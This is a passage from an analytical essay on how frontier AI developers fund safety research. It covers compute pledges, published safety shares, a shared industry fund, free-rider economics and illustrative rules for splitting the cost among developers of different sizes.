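Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. The company could have argued that other teams' work counted toward the pledge, since it said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But without a rule for what counted, nobody could have shown that it kept the promise. The sources thought Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to get compute for it, and they said he had no role in directing the team after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. A written definition and an outside auditor would probably have helped the team more than a pledge of a higher percentage of compute.

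In its August 2026 statement on pacing, OpenAI promised to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research but didn't specify a share of its resources. It also estimated that monitoring its own models takes 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. That figure is separate from the pledge, and outsiders can't convert it into a share of OpenAI's total compute because the company didn't disclose how much of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

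### A third of the budget

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) cites a 2024 *Science* article in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Unlike the amount in OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, this amount would grow with the budget.

The only comparable figure published by a frontier developer is far below a third. The Israeli newspaper Globes reports that Anthropic examined its compute use from 13 to 20 July 2026 and found that safety received about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the compute for research led by AI. The comparison is rough, because a budget also includes salaries, and safety research may need more people and fewer chips than capabilities research does. Anthropic also measured only one week,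 and Gan notes that it relied on best-effort labels to decide what counted as safety.

Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same 6 to 12 percent as compute for "safety monitoring", which would be much narrower than safety research. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic has proposed its measurements as a way for AI companies to communicate the pace of development, but the figures will be hard to compare until the companies agree on a definition.

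Even 6 percent of research compute is a lot at a company as large as Anthropic. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If all the rest went to research, safety received about 4.4 percent of the total. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, that share equals about 50,000 H100s. A developer with a tenth of Anthropic's compute would have to use 44 percent of its own for safety to match that amount.

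No smaller developer seems to have published what it spends on safety. Safety grades are a poor substitute, because they also reflect how a company is run and how much it discloses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the best overall grade and failed xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral, which came last. A shortage of money or chips might explain part of Mistral's result, but it can't explain xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh, since xAI had more than 600,000 H100-equivalents.

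### The shared fund

Some developers also pay into a common fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that launched a fund for independent safety research in October 2023. The forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* puts the first commitments at over $10 million, including gifts from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* still describes it as a $10 million-plus initiative, so it doesn't seem to have grown much. The fund has made two rounds of grants and will spend what remains on narrow, urgent projects.

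The Forum doesn't publish how much each company gave, so outsiders can't tell whether the largest company gave the most. The split hardly matters, because the total is so small compared with what developers spend on compute. Under its 2026 contract with SpaceX, for example, Anthropic pays $10 million for data centres about every six hours.

### Why the largest member pays more than its share

The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser studied a similar problem in NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). When one member strengthened its defences against a common enemy, the others became safer too, whether or not they had paid. The largest members had the most to protect, so they went on spending after the smaller ones had stopped. Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964 the members with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of their national income on defence.

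The four developers could easily end up in the same position. Suppose, with invented figures, that *x* million dollars of published safety research is worth 40√*x* million dollars to the four together, and that each receives a share of this benefit equal to its share of compute. A developer that cares only about its own profit keeps spending until another dollar would return less than a dollar to it. If no other developer paid, A would fund $100 million of research, B $36 million, C $9 million and D $1 million.

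But A also funds research, and once it has paid its $100 million, another dollar of research is worth only 60 cents to B, 30 cents to C and 10 cents to D, so none of them adds anything. D gets $20 million worth of benefit without paying. A stops at $100 million too, although the four would gain most in total if together they funded $400 million.

They would all choose $400 million if they first agreed to split every dollar 50, 30, 15 and 5. D would then pay 5 cents of each dollar and receive 5 percent of the resulting benefit. This is a good argument for charging each developer in proportion to its compute, at least where benefits are also proportional to compute. But it would be difficult to get the smaller developers to agree. D's benefit would rise from $20 million to $40 million, but it would pay $20 million, so it would be no better off than when A paid for everything. Nor would B or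 C. A would receive the whole gain of $100 million, so it would have to offer the others something in return unless a law required them to pay.

The theory fits research that developers can publish and reuse, such as a better way to detect deception in a model. Askell and colleagues note that companies that enter a market late can often rely on the leader's research, and they expect companies to underinvest in safety that mainly benefits people other than their customers. They also warn against assuming that companies care only about profit, because staff and investors often care about the effects of their companies' products. Such concern may be one reason Anthropic, only third in compute at the end of 2025, earned the best safety grade.

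### Work that D can't leave to others

The theory doesn't fit the work of testing and securing a developer's own models. If A shows that its model refuses to help with weapons, D still doesn't know whether its own model would refuse. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began isolating any research that runs code written by a model, which took a lot of engineering and delayed its research. D could copy the design, but it would still have to build the system and pay staff to respond to its alarms.

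The compute needed for monitoring partly adjusts to a developer's size without any rule. If monitoring takes 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers, A needs 2 units to monitor 10 units of inference, and D needs 0.2 to monitor 1. D therefore can't claim special hardship. It also shouldn't count this compute towards its share of common research, since monitoring mostly protects people from D's own models.

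### Three ways to split the bill

Suppose developers A, B, C and D have 50, 30, 15 and 5 units of compute and want to set aside a total of 10 units for safety research that they will publish. The table shows three ways to divide the 10 units among them, with each developer's contribution as a percentage of its own compute in brackets.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Total | A's remaining compute compared with D's |
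|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage | 5 (10%) | 3 (10%) | 1.5 (10%) | 0.5 (10%) | 10 | 10 times |
| Same amount | 2.5 (5%) | 2.5 (8%) | 2.5 (17%) | 2.5 (50%) | 10 | 19 times |
| Rising percentage | 6 (12%) | 3 (10%) | 0.9 (6%) | 0.1 (2%) | 10 | 9 times |

Asking every developer for the same amount is plainly unfair to D. In the earlier example, D used 3 units a year to improve its models and needed 2 to train a competitive one, which took eight months. If D took its contribution from those 3 units, training that model would take four years under this rule, but only about ten months if everyone gave the same percentage. The developers could lower the amount to something D could spare, such as 0.5 units each, but that would raise only 2 units in total.

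The other two rules produce fairly similar contributions. Under the rising percentage, D contributes 0.4 units less than under a flat 10 percent, C contributes 0.6 less, and A contributes one more, or 2 percent of its compute. A can spare that unit, and on the argument from capacity it should probably contribute it. The flat percentage has a practical advantage, though, because no developer can reduce its contribution by changing its size on paper. A could do so under a rising percentage by splitting into two companies, and C and D could do so under equal amounts by merging.

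As with the common set of safety tests, the larger developers must provide most of the research, and D's share barely affects the total. But under the flat rule D owes only 0.5 units and gets access to the results of 9.5 units of other developers' work, so it has no good reason not to contribute.

The larger developers may also be better able to do the work. OpenAI argued, when it announced a grant to The Alignment Project, which funds independent research, that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do alignment research that requires frontier models and a lot of compute. D's half unit might be too little for such experiments. D could instead pay into a common fund or lend researchers to A. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum safety shares under which each company would do its own research and publish it, which could leave D running experiments too small to be useful.

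### Customers or capability research

A developer can free up compute for safety research by taking it from serving customers or from making models more capable, and Gan's funding model compares these two sources. Like Gan's model of racing, it covers an 18-month takeoff period and uses an illustrative 75 percent chance of catastrophe, but it has one developer under a regulator instead of several rivals. The developer starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers.

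If the pledged compute comes from serving customers, they get less service during the takeoff period, but each new capability arrives on time. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. As in the racing model, this gives safety researchers longer to learn but also prolongs exposure to dangerous models. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the compute that will become available when capability research is finished.

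In the baseline, where the extra safety compute should come from depends on how much of its compute the developer could use to serve customers after the takeoff period. Gan puts the threshold at 63.5 percent, above which the extra compute should come from customers alone and below which some should also come from capability research. If all the chips used for capability research could switch to customers at once, customers would end up with 95 percent of the compute. They would lose a great deal if that were delayed, so taking compute from them earlier does less harm. If none of those chips could switch, perhaps because the developer had built them into systems suited only to training, customers would stay at 45 percent and lose much less from a delay.

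Gan then limits customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Within that limit, the safety share can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent throughout the period, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. Safety research then starts with more than a third of the compute and returns to 5 percent by the time the developer is halfway to the final level of capability. Early research helps more because it makes every later model safer, and customers lose less because the first models are the least useful to them. When the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

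The 63.5 percent threshold is very uncertain because it depends on how quickly the value of additional service to customers falls off. If it falls off faster than in the baseline, the threshold rises to 240 percent, which no customer share can reach, so the compute should always come from capability research. If it falls off more slowly, the threshold drops to 43 percent. The threshold also rises when customers give up more, because each further cut hurts them more.

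The answer also changes if capability research already takes more than about 64 percent of a developer's compute. Slowing that research then does so little harm that the compute for extra safety work should come from it, however much compute customers could use later. Anthropic may be in this position, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those figures that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

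A developer left to itself would probably take the compute for safety work from what it uses to serve customers. In Gan's model of racing, companies that had to do more safety work did this and raced harder. OpenAI told reporters that it wouldn't pass the cost of its monitoring on to customers, but that concerns prices. The monitoring could still leave fewer chips to serve them, as in Gan's model.

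A pledge should specify both the amount of compute and where it will come from. OpenAI's 2023 pledge didn't specify the source, and the White House Accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. An auditor would also need to tell safety research from capability research, which is hard when the same experiment serves both. Anthropic has disclosed more than any other developer, but it doesn't yet keep the accounts an auditor would need. It states in its stock market filing that it manages its compute as a single pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".
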